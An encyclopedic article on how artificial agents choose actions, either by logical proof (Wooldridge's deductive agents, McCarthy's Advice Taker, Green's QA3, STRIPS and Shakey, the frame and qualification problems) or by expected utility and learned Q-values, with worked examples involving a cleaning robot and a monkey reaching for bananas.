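# Choosing actions by logical proof or by learned value estimates in artificial agents

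## Two ways for an agent to choose an action

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. A thermostat is a simple example, and a space probe that must handle a fault too far from Earth for ground crew to respond in time is a more demanding one. An agent must repeatedly choose its next action, and researchers have built two broad kinds of agent that do this differently. A logic-based agent uses explicit rules and facts to derive which action to take. A value-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimated value and corrects its estimates from the results. Both approaches date back to the 1950s. John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would derive its actions, late in that decade, and checkers programs from the same decade learned to judge positions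 better.

### Choosing by proof

Michael Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter from the late 1990s, divides an agent into three functions. The function *see* turns the current state of the environment into a percept, which is one item of sensory input, such as "dirt here". The function *next* uses the percept to update the agent's stored information. The function *action* takes the updated store and returns one action from a fixed list. In a logic-based agent, the store is a database, written Δ, of sentences in first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts about objects and general rules over them. Wooldridge's examples include Open(valve221) and Temperature(reactor4726, 321). These sentences work roughly like a person's beliefs, and they can be wrong if, for example, a sensor is faulty or the valve has closed since the last reading.

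Alongside the database the programmer supplies a set of deduction rules, ρ. Facts and rules together make up the agent's theory. A proof is a chain of steps that starts from the facts and in which every step follows by one of the rules; Δ ⊢ρ φ means that such a chain leads from Δ to the sentence φ, or in other words that φ is provable. Some of the sentences have the form Do(a), where a names an action, and the programmer tries to write the theory so that whenever Do(a) is provable, a is the best action in the situation that Δ describes. Choosing then becomes theorem proving:

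1. Take the actions in order and try to prove Do(a) for each. Return the first action for which a proof exists.
2. If there is none, go through the list again and try to prove ¬Do(a), "do not do a". Return the first action for which no such proof exists.
3. If the theory prohibits every action, return nothing.

Payne's (2013) lecture slides *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, which build on Wooldridge's material, describe step 1 as a search for an action that is "explicitly prescribed" and step 2 as a search for one that is "not excluded". Step 2 therefore treats any action the theory doesn't prohibit as permitted. If the theory doesn't apply to the situation, it prohibits nothing, and the agent takes whichever action the programmer listed first.

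Wooldridge runs the procedure on a small cleaning robot in a room of nine squares, numbered (0,0) to (2,2). The robot starts on (0,0) facing north. Its sensor detects dirt only directly underneath, and it has three actions: turn (90 degrees to the right), forward and suck. In(x,y) gives its position, Facing(d) its direction, and Dirt(x,y) the presence of dirt. After each action *next* deletes the old facts of these kinds and writes in the new ones. The rules begin as follows. The first stands in logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and the arrow for "if … then", and the other four in words:

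- In(x,y) ∧ Dirt(x,y) → Do(suck)
- If the robot is on (0,0), faces north and has no dirt beneath it, then Do(forward).
- The same conditions on (0,1) also lead to Do(forward).
- If it has reached (0,2), still faces north and has no dirt beneath it, then Do(turn).
- Once it faces east on that square, Do(forward) follows.

Suppose there is dirt on (0,2) and (1,2), as in Payne's drawing of the room. On (0,0) the sensor detects nothing, so the database holds only In(0,0) and Facing(north), and the agent treats the lack of a Dirt fact as meaning there is no dirt. It fails to prove Do(turn), then proves Do(forward) and moves. The same thing happens on (0,1). On (0,2) the agent perceives dirt and adds Dirt(0,2) to the database. The rule for turning does not apply now, but Do(suck) is provable, so the agent cleans the square. With the dirt gone, it turns east, moves to (1,2) and cleans again. Similar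 rules take it through (1,1) to (2,2) and back to the start. Payne also draws other runs that the room would allow, such as turning at once and moving along the bottom row, but the rules select only one run.

The last rule in the list has no condition about dirt, although Wooldridge remarks that every movement rule must check for it so that only one action is ever provable. Normally this does no harm, because the robot has already cleaned (0,2) by the time it faces east. But if fresh dirt fell there while it was turning, Do(forward) and Do(suck) would both be provable, and the robot would drive away from the dirt if its program listed forward before suck. Even this five-line theory therefore depends on an unstated assumption that no dirt falls during the turn. The goal of a clean floor does not appear in the rules either. Wooldridge worked out a good route himself and wrote rules that make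 the robot follow it.

Wooldridge writes that a literal attempt to build agents this way would be "more or less entirely impractical". Proof takes time, and the world may change before the agent finishes. The agent finds the action that was best when it started reasoning, a property Wooldridge calls calculative rationality. In full first-order logic, a search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may run for ever if there is none, and step 1 of the procedure requires the agent to establish that one action has no proof before it tries the next. Wooldridge's slides, *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, list three ways to avoid these problems: use a weaker logic, use symbols without logic, or do the reasoning at design time and leave only its results in the running agent.

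A logical agent whose sensor is a video camera has to turn images into true sentences such as Dirt(0,1). Wooldridge described this step as essentially unsolved, which was a fair judgement in the 1990s. Networks trained on images can now do much of this, but they make errors, and an agent that reasons by proof treats those errors as facts.

In return, the designer gets a clear meaning for every part of the program. One can read a rule, ask whether it is true, and trace any action back to the rules and facts that produced it.

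### Choosing by expected utility

The cleaning robot's actions always work, but most actions can fail. *Rational decisions*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Stuart Russell's, illustrates the difficulty with a traveller deciding how many minutes before a flight to leave for the airport. She cannot be sure how long the trip will take, because she cannot see the whole road, the traffic data are noisy, and a tyre may burst. A rule that an hour is enough is false on some days. A rule that adds "provided there is no accident, no flat tyre and no closed bridge" may be true, but she cannot apply it because she cannot establish those conditions before she leaves. She could leave a day early and be nearly certain of arriving on time, but few people would call that the best action.

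Expected utility deals with this by giving up certainty. Each possible outcome o gets a utility U(o), a number stating how good it is for the agent, and the value of an action a is the average of these numbers weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o)

Here P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes it. If the three values are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now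 yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the agent leaves it. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding the same number to each, never changes the decision.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument in 1944 for judging an action by the average utility of its outcomes rather than by its worst outcome. As HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, they derived the averaging rule from four axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes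 C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option, C. If an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, then, according to LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, some utility function exists whose expected value those preferences maximise. The theorem doesn't specify the function, and an agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* reviews empirical and conceptual objections to the theory. Completeness is an obvious axiom to question, since there may be no good answer to whether a monk's life or a libertine's contains more good, and assigning utilities forces one.

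### Learning the values

The formula needs probabilities and utilities, and a designer may have neither. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and receiving rewards, replaces them with experience. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. The textbook of David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the section *Learning from Experiences*, cuts the agent's history into records of the form ⟨s, a, r, s′⟩: the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and ended up in state s′. Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, keeps a value estimate Q(s,a) for every pair of state and action, and after each record it corrects one entry:

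Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old entry. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state s′, so γ max Q(s′,a′) is the agent's current estimate of what it can still collect from there if it acts well. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Adding r gives a new estimate of the action's value, and subtracting the old entry gives the error. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error each update corrects. A small α makes the entry change slowly and behave like an average over many experiences, while α = 1 would let the latest experience overwrite everything before it. The agent stores only how well things went, without a description of the world that would explain why an action led where it did.

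A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and the obvious policy is to take the action with the highest Q. An agent that does only this can get stuck, because it never corrects a low estimate for an action it has stopped taking. The agent therefore needs to explore, which means occasionally taking an action that does not look best in order to learn its value. One common method is to pick a random action with a small fixed probability. Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy when the number of states is finite, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely.

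Exploration can reduce an agent's reward, and the size of the loss depends on how the agent learns. Sutton and Barto (2018) give a standard example in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook. The agent crosses a grid on which the shortest path from start to goal runs along the edge of a cliff. O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control* describes a version in which each step gives a reward of −1, while a step off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will always choose the best action from the next square on. The squares along the edge therefore keep good estimates, and the agent continues to walk there, although a random exploratory step sometimes takes it over the cliff. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the action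 that the agent actually takes next, so its estimates include the risk of exploratory steps, and it settles on a path further from the edge. While both agents explore, Sarsa collects more reward per episode, even though Q-learning has found the shorter route.

### One staircase, both ways

Suppose the cleaning robot is next to a staircase and can either move forward or turn away. Moving forward cleans a patch of dirt, which is worth 10, but the robot may fall down the stairs, which is worth −500. Turning away is worth 0. If the risk of a fall is 5%, the expected utility of moving forward is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−500) = −15.5, so the robot should turn away. If the risk is 1%, the expected utility is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = +4.9, so the robot should move forward. The better action changes when the risk is 1 in 51, a little under 2%.

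A logic-based agent could instead have the rule that if moving forward might end in a fall, then ¬Do(forward). This rule forbids the move whether the risk is 5%, 1% or one in a million. But Wooldridge's procedure checks for prohibitions only after it has failed to prove any Do(a), so if a navigation rule still prescribes forward on that square, the agent moves without checking the prohibition. To prevent this, the programmer has to add "and there is no risk of falling" to every rule that ends in Do(forward).

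The flat rule is irrational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard because it breaks continuity, ranking every gamble between a clean floor and a fall below turning away, however small the chance of a fall. This fault is less serious than it sounds, because to use expected utility the robot must tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, which is hard to do by observation. Fifty moves in a row without a fall would happen about 61% of the time at the lower risk and still about 8% of the time at the higher one. The flat rule needs no such estimate. It also gives what Wooldridge calls an invariant, a property that holds in every possible history of the agent in its environment; his example is a reactor controller under which the reactor never blows up. The invariant holds only if the robot's information is correct, so a robot whose sensor misses the stairs will obey the rule and still fall.

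A programmer could also write a finer rule that forbids the move only when the risk exceeds one in 51. This rule would match the expected-utility verdict exactly until the value of the dirt changed. With dirt worth 30, moving forward at a 5% risk has an expected utility of +3.5, but the rule still forbids it because the programmer calculated the threshold in advance for one set of numbers. The maximising agent depends on its numbers too. *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of lecture slides based on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, says that maximising expected utility gives the best average performance, provided the utility function correctly reflects how well the agent is doing. If a fall wrecks the robot permanently, the −500 has to include the value of all the cleaning it will never do.

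Now take away the probabilities and let the robot learn. Treat each move as a complete task, so that nothing follows it and the term with γ is zero, and set the step size to 0.1 and the first estimate to 0. Suppose the robot moves forward twice without trouble and then falls:

- first success: 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1.0
- second success: 1.0 + 0.1 × (10 − 1.0) = 1.9
- fall: 1.9 + 0.1 × (−500 − 1.9) = −48.29

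The learner discovers the danger of stairs by falling down them. Until then, each clean move raises its estimate of the action's value. If the risk of a fall is 5%, thirteen clean moves in a row are slightly more likely than not, and they would raise the estimate to about 7.5, although the action's true expected utility is −15.5. After a fall, the estimate is too low whether the true risk is 5% or 1%. This hardly matters at 5%, because turning away is correct anyway, but at 1% the robot should make the move, and it will refuse forever if it always takes the action that looks best. Exploration can correct the estimate, but raising it above zero takes seventeen more clean moves, each of which risks another fall.

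The robot also can't apply what it learned at one staircase to another, because a plain table of Q values has a separate entry for each square and direction. The entry for a second staircase is still 0. A single logical rule about stairs covers every staircase in the building.

### Derived or maximised, given or learned

The two kinds of agent differ in how they choose an action and in where their knowledge comes from. The cleaning robot derives its actions from rules that somebody supplied, while a Q-learner chooses the action with the highest value it has learned. These are the textbook cases, but an agent can also derive actions from learned rules or maximise values that somebody supplied.

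Poole and Mackworth's *One-Off Decisions* describes an agent that maximises expected utility using a model it is given. A delivery robot can take a short way past some stairs, with a 20% risk of an accident, or a long way with a 1% risk. It can also wear pads, which slow it down but soften a fall. The designer supplies all the probabilities and rates every outcome between 0 and 100. The best choice is the short way with pads, which scores 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The long way scores at most 79.2, without pads. The robot can calculate this without ever having fallen. An agent might have to fall in order to learn from experience, but maximising does not itself require that. Reza's *Q-Learning (implementation)* makes the same distinction for tasks with many steps. If the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are all known, a program can compute the best policy by value iteration.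 Q-learning is for cases where some of them are unknown.

An agent that both learns and maximises can also do so by counting how often each action led to each result, treating the frequencies as probabilities, and putting them into the expected-utility formula. After two successes and one fall, this agent would estimate the risk at one in three and the value of moving forward at −160, compared with −48.29 for Q-learning. Three experiences are far too few for either figure to be reliable. But the counting agent has a model of the world that it can reuse if the value of dirt changes, while the Q-learner has a single number that combines the risk of falling with the value of the dirt.

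The remaining combination is an agent that derives its actions from knowledge it has learned. Its knowledge is an action model, a formal description of when each action is possible and what it changes. A learning program compares the states before and after each action and infers conditions and effects that fit them. If moving forward took the robot one square ahead wherever the floor continued and made it fall wherever the floor ended, the program can record "the floor continues" as a condition for moving safely. A symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then uses this model as it would one written by a person. The model remains usable when the goal changes because it describes what actions do, not how desirable their results are. One family of methods is cautious enough that, under its assumptions, every plan made with the learned model will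 also work in the world. Many of these methods, however, assume that an action has the same effect whenever its conditions hold. If a step beside the stairs succeeds only nineteen times in twenty, the program must either find a hidden condition that distinguishes the failures or include probabilities in its model.

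## Early robots and programs that planned by proving theorems

Symbolic planners descend from the Advice Taker, a program McCarthy (1958) proposed in *Programs with Common Sense*. It would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and carry out any command it derived from them.

### The Advice Taker

McCarthy's eventual aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do, and he thought existing learning programs were far from this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position. But no scheme McCarthy knew of could discover an idea as abstract as the opposition, a principle in checkers about which side will have to give way.

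McCarthy attributed this to how such programs store knowledge. A network of artificial neurons or a list of machine instructions can represent any behaviour, but a small, sensible change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in either, whereas it often corresponds to a small change in a set of sentences. If you tell a driver that a bridge is closed, she changes her route, and you don't need to know anything about her brain. McCarthy wanted people to be able to correct a program in the same way. He argued that a program can learn only what somebody could have told it, so he worked on telling first and left learning for later. People could also add statements at any time, because the order of statements matters much less than the order of instructions.

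His one worked example concerns a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. His car is at home too. The program has 16 premises, which fall into these groups:

- Where things are: at(I,desk), at(desk,home), at(car,home), at(home,county) and at(airport,county). A further rule makes "at" transitive, so that whatever is at the desk is also at home.
- What is feasible: inside a walkable place one can walk from any spot to any other, and inside a drivable place one can drive from wherever the car is, provided one is at the car. Home is walkable and the county is drivable.
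- What going achieves: after going from x to y, one is at y.
- The goal: want(at(I,airport)).
- How actions combine: if one action leads from x to z and another leads from z to v, then doing both in order leads from x to v. The last premise turns this into behaviour. If x holds now, "do y, then z" leads from x to w, and the agent wants w, then do(y).

From these premises the Advice Taker derives that a man at the desk can walk to the car, and that once at the car he can drive from home to the airport. It then derives where each trip would leave him and joins the two into one program that leads from the desk to the airport. Since he wants to be at the airport, the last premise yields do(go(desk,car,walking)), and deriving this sentence starts the action. The Advice Taker works in cycles, so it would derive the instruction to drive later, from wherever the walk had left him.

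McCarthy also sketched how the program might find these 16 premises among everything else it had stored. It would first search for facts stored under the exact goal, want(at(I,airport)). It would then search under the more general want(at(I,x)), where it would find the rules about walking and driving, and then under want(x), where it would find the rules about combining actions. He left the details to another paper.

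The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the proposal half-baked in *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed record of the exchange. He argued that if "at" meant being close to something, it could not be transitive, or everything would be close to everything else. The example also left out time, although the right action depends on when the flight leaves and how fast the car goes, and it ignored the possibility that a taxi might be cheaper. His main objection concerned how a machine would pick the few relevant premises out of millions of stored facts. People often fail at this themselves, and he thought a sound version of the argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

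McCarthy replied that "at" stood for the transitive relation between a place and a part of it. The logic was meant to be "faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed", and its conclusion was a command to walk to the car, not a guarantee of reaching the airport. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he held that the conceptual difficulties already appear in a toy example and that anyone who solved them there could easily add the complexity.

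The taxi is a bigger problem than this reply suggests. McCarthy's last premise turns any plan that would work into a command. Once told about taxis, the program can derive a command to call one, but it can still derive the command to walk to the car, and no premise compares the two. In ordinary logic, a new sentence never removes an old conclusion. This is awkward for a program designed to take advice, because telling it "take a taxi today" adds a second command and leaves the first in force.

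### Getting a plan out of a proof

McCarthy and Hayes wrote *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) partly to answer Bar-Hillel. They set aside how a program finds a proof and asked what language could state the facts so that the solution follows from them. They also considered evolving intelligent programs by mutation and selection, and warned that a program "might get out of control" if its designer did not understand its intelligence.

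Their language is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the agent states only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a given place. The expression result(p,σ,s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. One can then write down what actions do, for instance that if p is at a safe in s and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from p opening it with that key.

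Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, showed how to get plans from such sentences automatically. His program, QA3, ran at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and used resolution, a mechanical form of proof by contradiction. To prove a claim, the program assumes that the claim is false and combines this assumption with the axioms until it finds a contradiction. Green added a placeholder called ANSWER, which the program carries through the proof and fills in along the way.

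In his simplest two-step example, an object is at b in the starting situation s₁. One axiom states that pushing it from b takes it to c, and another that pushing it from c takes it to d. The program has to prove that there is a situation in which the object is at d.

1. It assumes the opposite, that the object is at d in no situation s, and attaches ANSWER(s).
2. If the object were ever at c, a push would bring it to d. So it is never at c either, and the blank becomes ANSWER(push(c,d,s)).
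3. If it were ever at b, a push would bring it to c. So it is never at b, and the blank becomes ANSWER(push(c,d,push(b,c,s))).
4. But it is at b in s₁. The program has its contradiction, and the blank now reads ANSWER(push(c,d,push(b,c,s₁))).

The innermost action comes first, so the plan is to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. QA3 solved the monkey-and-bananas puzzle the same way, finding a plan in which the monkey moves a box under the bananas, climbs it and reaches for them. The method could also produce plans with branches ("if you are at b do this, otherwise do that") and plans in which a robot stops to ask for directions.

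### The frame problem

The same problem arose in both works. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person could start a conversation with somebody by looking up their number and dialling it. The proof failed because the axioms didn't imply that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number, so McCarthy and Hayes had to add that as an extra assumption.

The same gap opens for every action and every fact that the action leaves alone. An agent with 20 actions and 50 facts that can change has 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs of action and fact. If each action changes three facts, 60 axioms describe changes, and the other 940 pairs each need a frame axiom, which states that this action does not affect that fact. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note from SRI, give an example of a frame axiom for a robot that moves about:

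OBJECT(u,s) ∧ AT(u,x,s) → AT(u,x,goto(y,z,s))

In words, an object at x is still at x after the robot has gone from y to z. General axioms with variables, like this one, cover many objects at once, so 1,000 is an upper limit. Even once the axioms are written, the prover must use them to prove again, after every step of a candidate plan, each unchanged fact that it needs. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, noted that in Green's approach this includes facts with no bearing on the task.

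The frame problem supports half of McCarthy's answer to Bar-Hillel, since it was a deep difficulty that showed up in a toy example. But scaling up was not easy, and the next program at SRI managed it by doing part of the work outside logic.

### STRIPS and Shakey

SRI's robot, Shakey, was a wheeled cart with a television camera, a range finder and bumpers. It had no arm, so it could change its world only by pushing things. Its first problem solver was QA3. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed STRIPS, which replaced QA3.

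STRIPS keeps a model of the world as a set of logical sentences. It describes an action by a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For pushing object k from m to n, with ATR giving the robot's position, the description is:

- precondition: ATR(m) ∧ AT(k,m)
- delete: ATR(m), AT(k,m)
- add: ATR(n), AT(k,n)

To compute an action's effect, the program deletes the sentences on one list and adds those on the other. All other sentences stay, so 20 actions need 20 descriptions and no frame axioms. STRIPS uses its theorem prover, a later version of QA3, only within a single model, for checks such as whether the goal already holds or whether an action is possible. To search from one model to the next, it uses means-ends analysis, a method from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver. It finds the difference between the present state and the goal, chooses an action that reduces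 it, and makes that action's precondition the next goal.

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in their paper on the STRIPS program, trace a task in which a robot must bring three boxes together. The robot starts at a, and the boxes are at b, c and d.

1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal and fails. In one branch of the unfinished proof, box 1 is already at b, so what is missing is boxes 2 and 3 at b.
2. Pushing box 2 to b would supply one missing piece. The precondition is that the robot is where box 2 is.
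3. The robot is at a and box 2 is at c, so the robot must first go to c. It can do that from a.
4. STRIPS applies the move to the model, deleting ATR(a) and adding ATR(c), and then applies the push.
5. From the new model it returns to the original goal and finds the rest of the plan in the same way: go from b to d and push box 3 to b.

The plan has four actions. Green's theorem prover never solved this version, although it did solve a simpler one that took two.

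Fikes and Nilsson also ran STRIPS on three tasks in a model of a corridor and four rooms.

| Task | Total time (seconds) | Time spent proving (seconds) | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light switch | 113.1 | 83.0 | 6 |
| Push three boxes together | 66.0 | 49.6 | 4 |
| Go to a point in another room | 123.0 | 104.9 | 5 |

Even with proof confined to single models, proving took between 73% and 85% of the time. The plan for the light switch has a comic flaw: the robot climbs onto a box, climbs off again, pushes the box to the switch and climbs back on. STRIPS stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, and this one does. (Shakey itself could neither climb boxes nor work switches.)

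A drawback of the lists is that STRIPS takes an action's effects from whatever the programmer put on them, whereas Green's system proves the effects from axioms. Suppose the program has derived the sentence that boxes 1 and 2 are next to each other from their positions, and the robot then moves box 1. The program must also delete that sentence, although it isn't on the delete list. Fikes and Nilsson handled this by recording the basic facts on which each derived sentence depends. STRIPS also produced only straight sequences of actions, without the branching plans that Green's system allowed.

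### Reiter's answer within logic

Raymond Reiter brought the economy of the lists back into logic in 1991. His idea was to write one axiom for each fluent, listing everything that can change it, instead of one for each pair of action and fact. With do(a,s) for the situation after action a, the axiom for the position of a box k is:

AT(k,y,do(a,s)) ↔ ∃m a = push(k,m,y) ∨ (AT(k,y,s) ∧ ¬∃n a = push(k,y,n))

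The double arrow means "exactly when". Box k is at y after an action exactly when the action pushed it there, or it was there already and the action did not push it away. Reiter called this kind of formula a successor-state axiom. To prove that box 3 is still at d after the robot goes from a to c, the prover only has to show that going is not pushing. For the agent with 20 actions and 50 facts, 50 such axioms and 20 preconditions replace up to 1,000 frame axioms.

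They also shorten the proof. To find out whether a fact holds at the end of a plan, the program replaces the fact with the right-hand side of its axiom, which refers to the situation one step earlier, and repeats this until the result refers only to the starting situation. The program then has to reason about just the initial facts, so proof again stays within a single state.

Reiter described his solution as one that works "sometimes". The designer must know every action that can change a fact, directly or indirectly. If a lamp stands on box 1, the axiom for the lamp's position has to include pushing the box. In their survey *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence*, Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams (1993) treat such side effects as a separate difficulty, the ramification problem. Golog, a language for programming agents, builds on Reiter's axioms.

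### Sensors, surprises and slow proofs

A robot that plans by proof needs a source of facts, which a solution to the frame problem does not provide. McCarthy and Hayes conceded that ordinary language cannot express what people know about recognising a particular face, and a formal language modelled on it cannot either. Researchers at SRI dealt with this by leaving perception to ordinary programs. Shakey's sensor routines could produce, confirm or refute logical statements. To check whether a clear path existed, the prover could call a FORTRAN path-finding routine instead of deducing the answer. This was sensible engineering, though the plans were only as reliable as those routines.

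These planners also assume that nothing changes unless the agent acts. This was mostly true in an SRI corridor full of boxes, unless someone moved a box during the minute or two that STRIPS took to compute a plan. In 1972, Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson addressed this with a separate execution program, PLANEX, which checked before each action how much of the plan could still reach the goal. It could repeat a failed step or skip an unnecessary one, and if no part of the plan still applied, the robot planned again. This method can handle a misplaced box, but it doesn't help an agent that must act before planning ends.

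A search for a proof may never end, so STRIPS stopped each one after a fixed amount of effort and used the unfinished proof to describe the difference between the present state and the goal. It could therefore plan for a goal that was already true but hard to prove. Restricting the language to a finite set of facts ensures that the search ends, but it may still take far too long. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in such a language is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems. Present-day symbolic planners rely on estimates of the distance to the goal to keep the search small.

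How well these programs worked depended heavily on how their axioms were worded. Green reports that several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, and that many of these axiom sets led to no solution. With a good set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc version easily, keeping 25 of the 98 statements it generated, though 12 of those 25 were not part of the proof. Raphael likewise found the efficiency of Green's approach very sensitive to the choice of predicates. Someone who wanted an answer in reasonable time therefore had to know quite a lot about how the program worked, whereas McCarthy had hoped an adviser would need to know little. Better provers didn't remove the difficulty. *How To Clear A Block*, a later attempt at planning by deduction, builds the frame axioms into the resolution rule but still needs challenging proofs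 for something as simple as clearing the top of a block.

### Exceptions without end

McCarthy and Hayes returned to the example of the telephone, where dialling a person's number puts you in conversation with them unless the page is missing from the phone book, somebody has inked out the number, the telephone system is out of order, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. They listed seven such exceptions and observed that anyone can think of more. If every exception goes into the precondition, the list never ends, and the agent can never prove that it may dial. This later became known as the qualification problem.

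Lee and colleagues think this problem is less serious than it looks, because a problem solver needs only knowledge relevant to its task. A ground engineer checking why an aircraft cannot take off does not consider the weather. But someone has to decide in advance what the engineer's task includes, which is close to Bar-Hillel's question about relevant facts.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed changing the logic instead. A rule would state that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, and the agent could conclude that it *probably* will, so long as this is consistent with everything else it knows. If the agent then learned that the telephone system was down, it would withdraw the conclusion. Logics of this kind are called non-monotonic, because new information can remove old conclusions. The usual example is an agent that is told something is a bird, concludes that it flies, and withdraws this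 on learning that it is a penguin. The Advice Taker needed this behaviour for the taxi. However, handling exceptions this way makes the search for proofs harder, because checking consistency means establishing that no contradiction follows, and McCarthy and Hayes noted that no program can do this in general.

In the mid-1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published another problem, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. The agent assumes that facts normally persist. The expected story, in which the victim dies, has one exception to this assumption, but so does a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. The leading non-monotonic logics gave no basis for preferring the first story. Reiter's axioms do give the expected answer, because they list the actions that unload a gun and waiting is not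 one of them.

McDermott (1987) then turned against the wider programme in *A critique of pure reason*. He criticised a project that Patrick Hayes had launched in 1978 to write down a large body of common-sense knowledge in first-order logic without worrying about the programs that would use it. McDermott argued that the project had made little progress because it wrongly assumed that most reasoning is deduction, or close to it. For example, a mechanic who hears a click and suspects a flat battery has not deduced the cause, since other faults make the same click. The criticism carried weight because McDermott was criticising his own side. Reichgelt (1987), in a review, lists him among the adherents of the position, alongside Hayes and McCarthy.

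The journal printed replies with the article. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed that most reasoning is not deductive, but objected to McDermott's regret at giving up the attractions of the logical method. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared him, not quite seriously, to a disillusioned communist, though one too reasonable to turn completely against logic. Israel also wanted to settle first what "logicism" means. Hewitt (1986), in a draft reply titled *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, found the critique valuable but somewhat superficial. McCarthy, in his private *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason (1986)*, agreed with McDermott that Hayes was on the wrong track, but blamed only his choice of formalism. Hayes had built everything on regions of space and time, which McCarthy thought made most everyday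 reasoning needlessly cumbersome. McCarthy admitted that a better general framework was not obvious.

### A planner that weighs risks

None of this gives a logic-based agent a way to choose between two plans that might both fail. McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching a probability to every sentence but rejected the idea, because it was unclear how to do this for general statements about all objects of a kind and because the agent would rarely have enough information to supply the numbers. They accepted, however, that the language would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events.

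In a 1977 paper subtitled *The Hungry Monkey*, Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull used a symbolic planner to propose sequences of actions and expected utility to judge them, counting the value of the goal, the cost of each step and the chance that it would fail. They used the same calculation to guide the search towards promising plans, and to help decide whether a test was worth making and how much planning to do.

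An example with invented numbers shows what this adds. Suppose the bananas are worth 100 to the monkey. The effort of pushing a nearby box into place counts as −10, and the box has a 60% chance of bearing the monkey's weight. For a distant box, the figures are −30 and 95%. Using the near box is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and using the far one is worth 0.95 × 100 − 30 = 65. The monkey could also test the near box first, which counts as −5, and fetch the far one only if the near one is weak. That plan is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 65 − 5 = 75, so the monkey should test. If the bananas are worth only 20, the far box is never worth fetching. Pushing the near box into place without a test is then worth 2, while testing first and giving up if the box is weak is worth 1, so the monkey should skip the test.

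A planner like STRIPS cannot make these distinctions. If both boxes can support the monkey in its model, both plans reach the goal, and the planner chooses whichever it finds first. If the model doesn't include the boxes' strength and the action requires a strong box, the planner finds no plan.

Feldman and Sproull's planner still needs someone to supply the probabilities and utilities, and how hard that is depends on the task. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, contrasts a cook's decision with a factory scheduler's. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, and must decide whether to break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. There are few outcomes and the cook can estimate the odds, so the cook can choose by calculating expected utility. The scheduler has to meet order dates, keep the machines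 busy, shorten the time that work spends in progress and avoid disrupting the shop floor. The sales staff care most about the order dates and the production managers about the machines, so any single utility function will leave some of them unhappy. The probabilities are also hard to supply because so many variables interact.

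## Game programs that learn the value of positions

Board games avoid both of the factory scheduler's difficulties. The rules define who wins, which fixes the utilities, and a program can learn the probabilities by playing thousands of games against itself. Researchers have therefore tested learned values on games since Samuel's checkers program.

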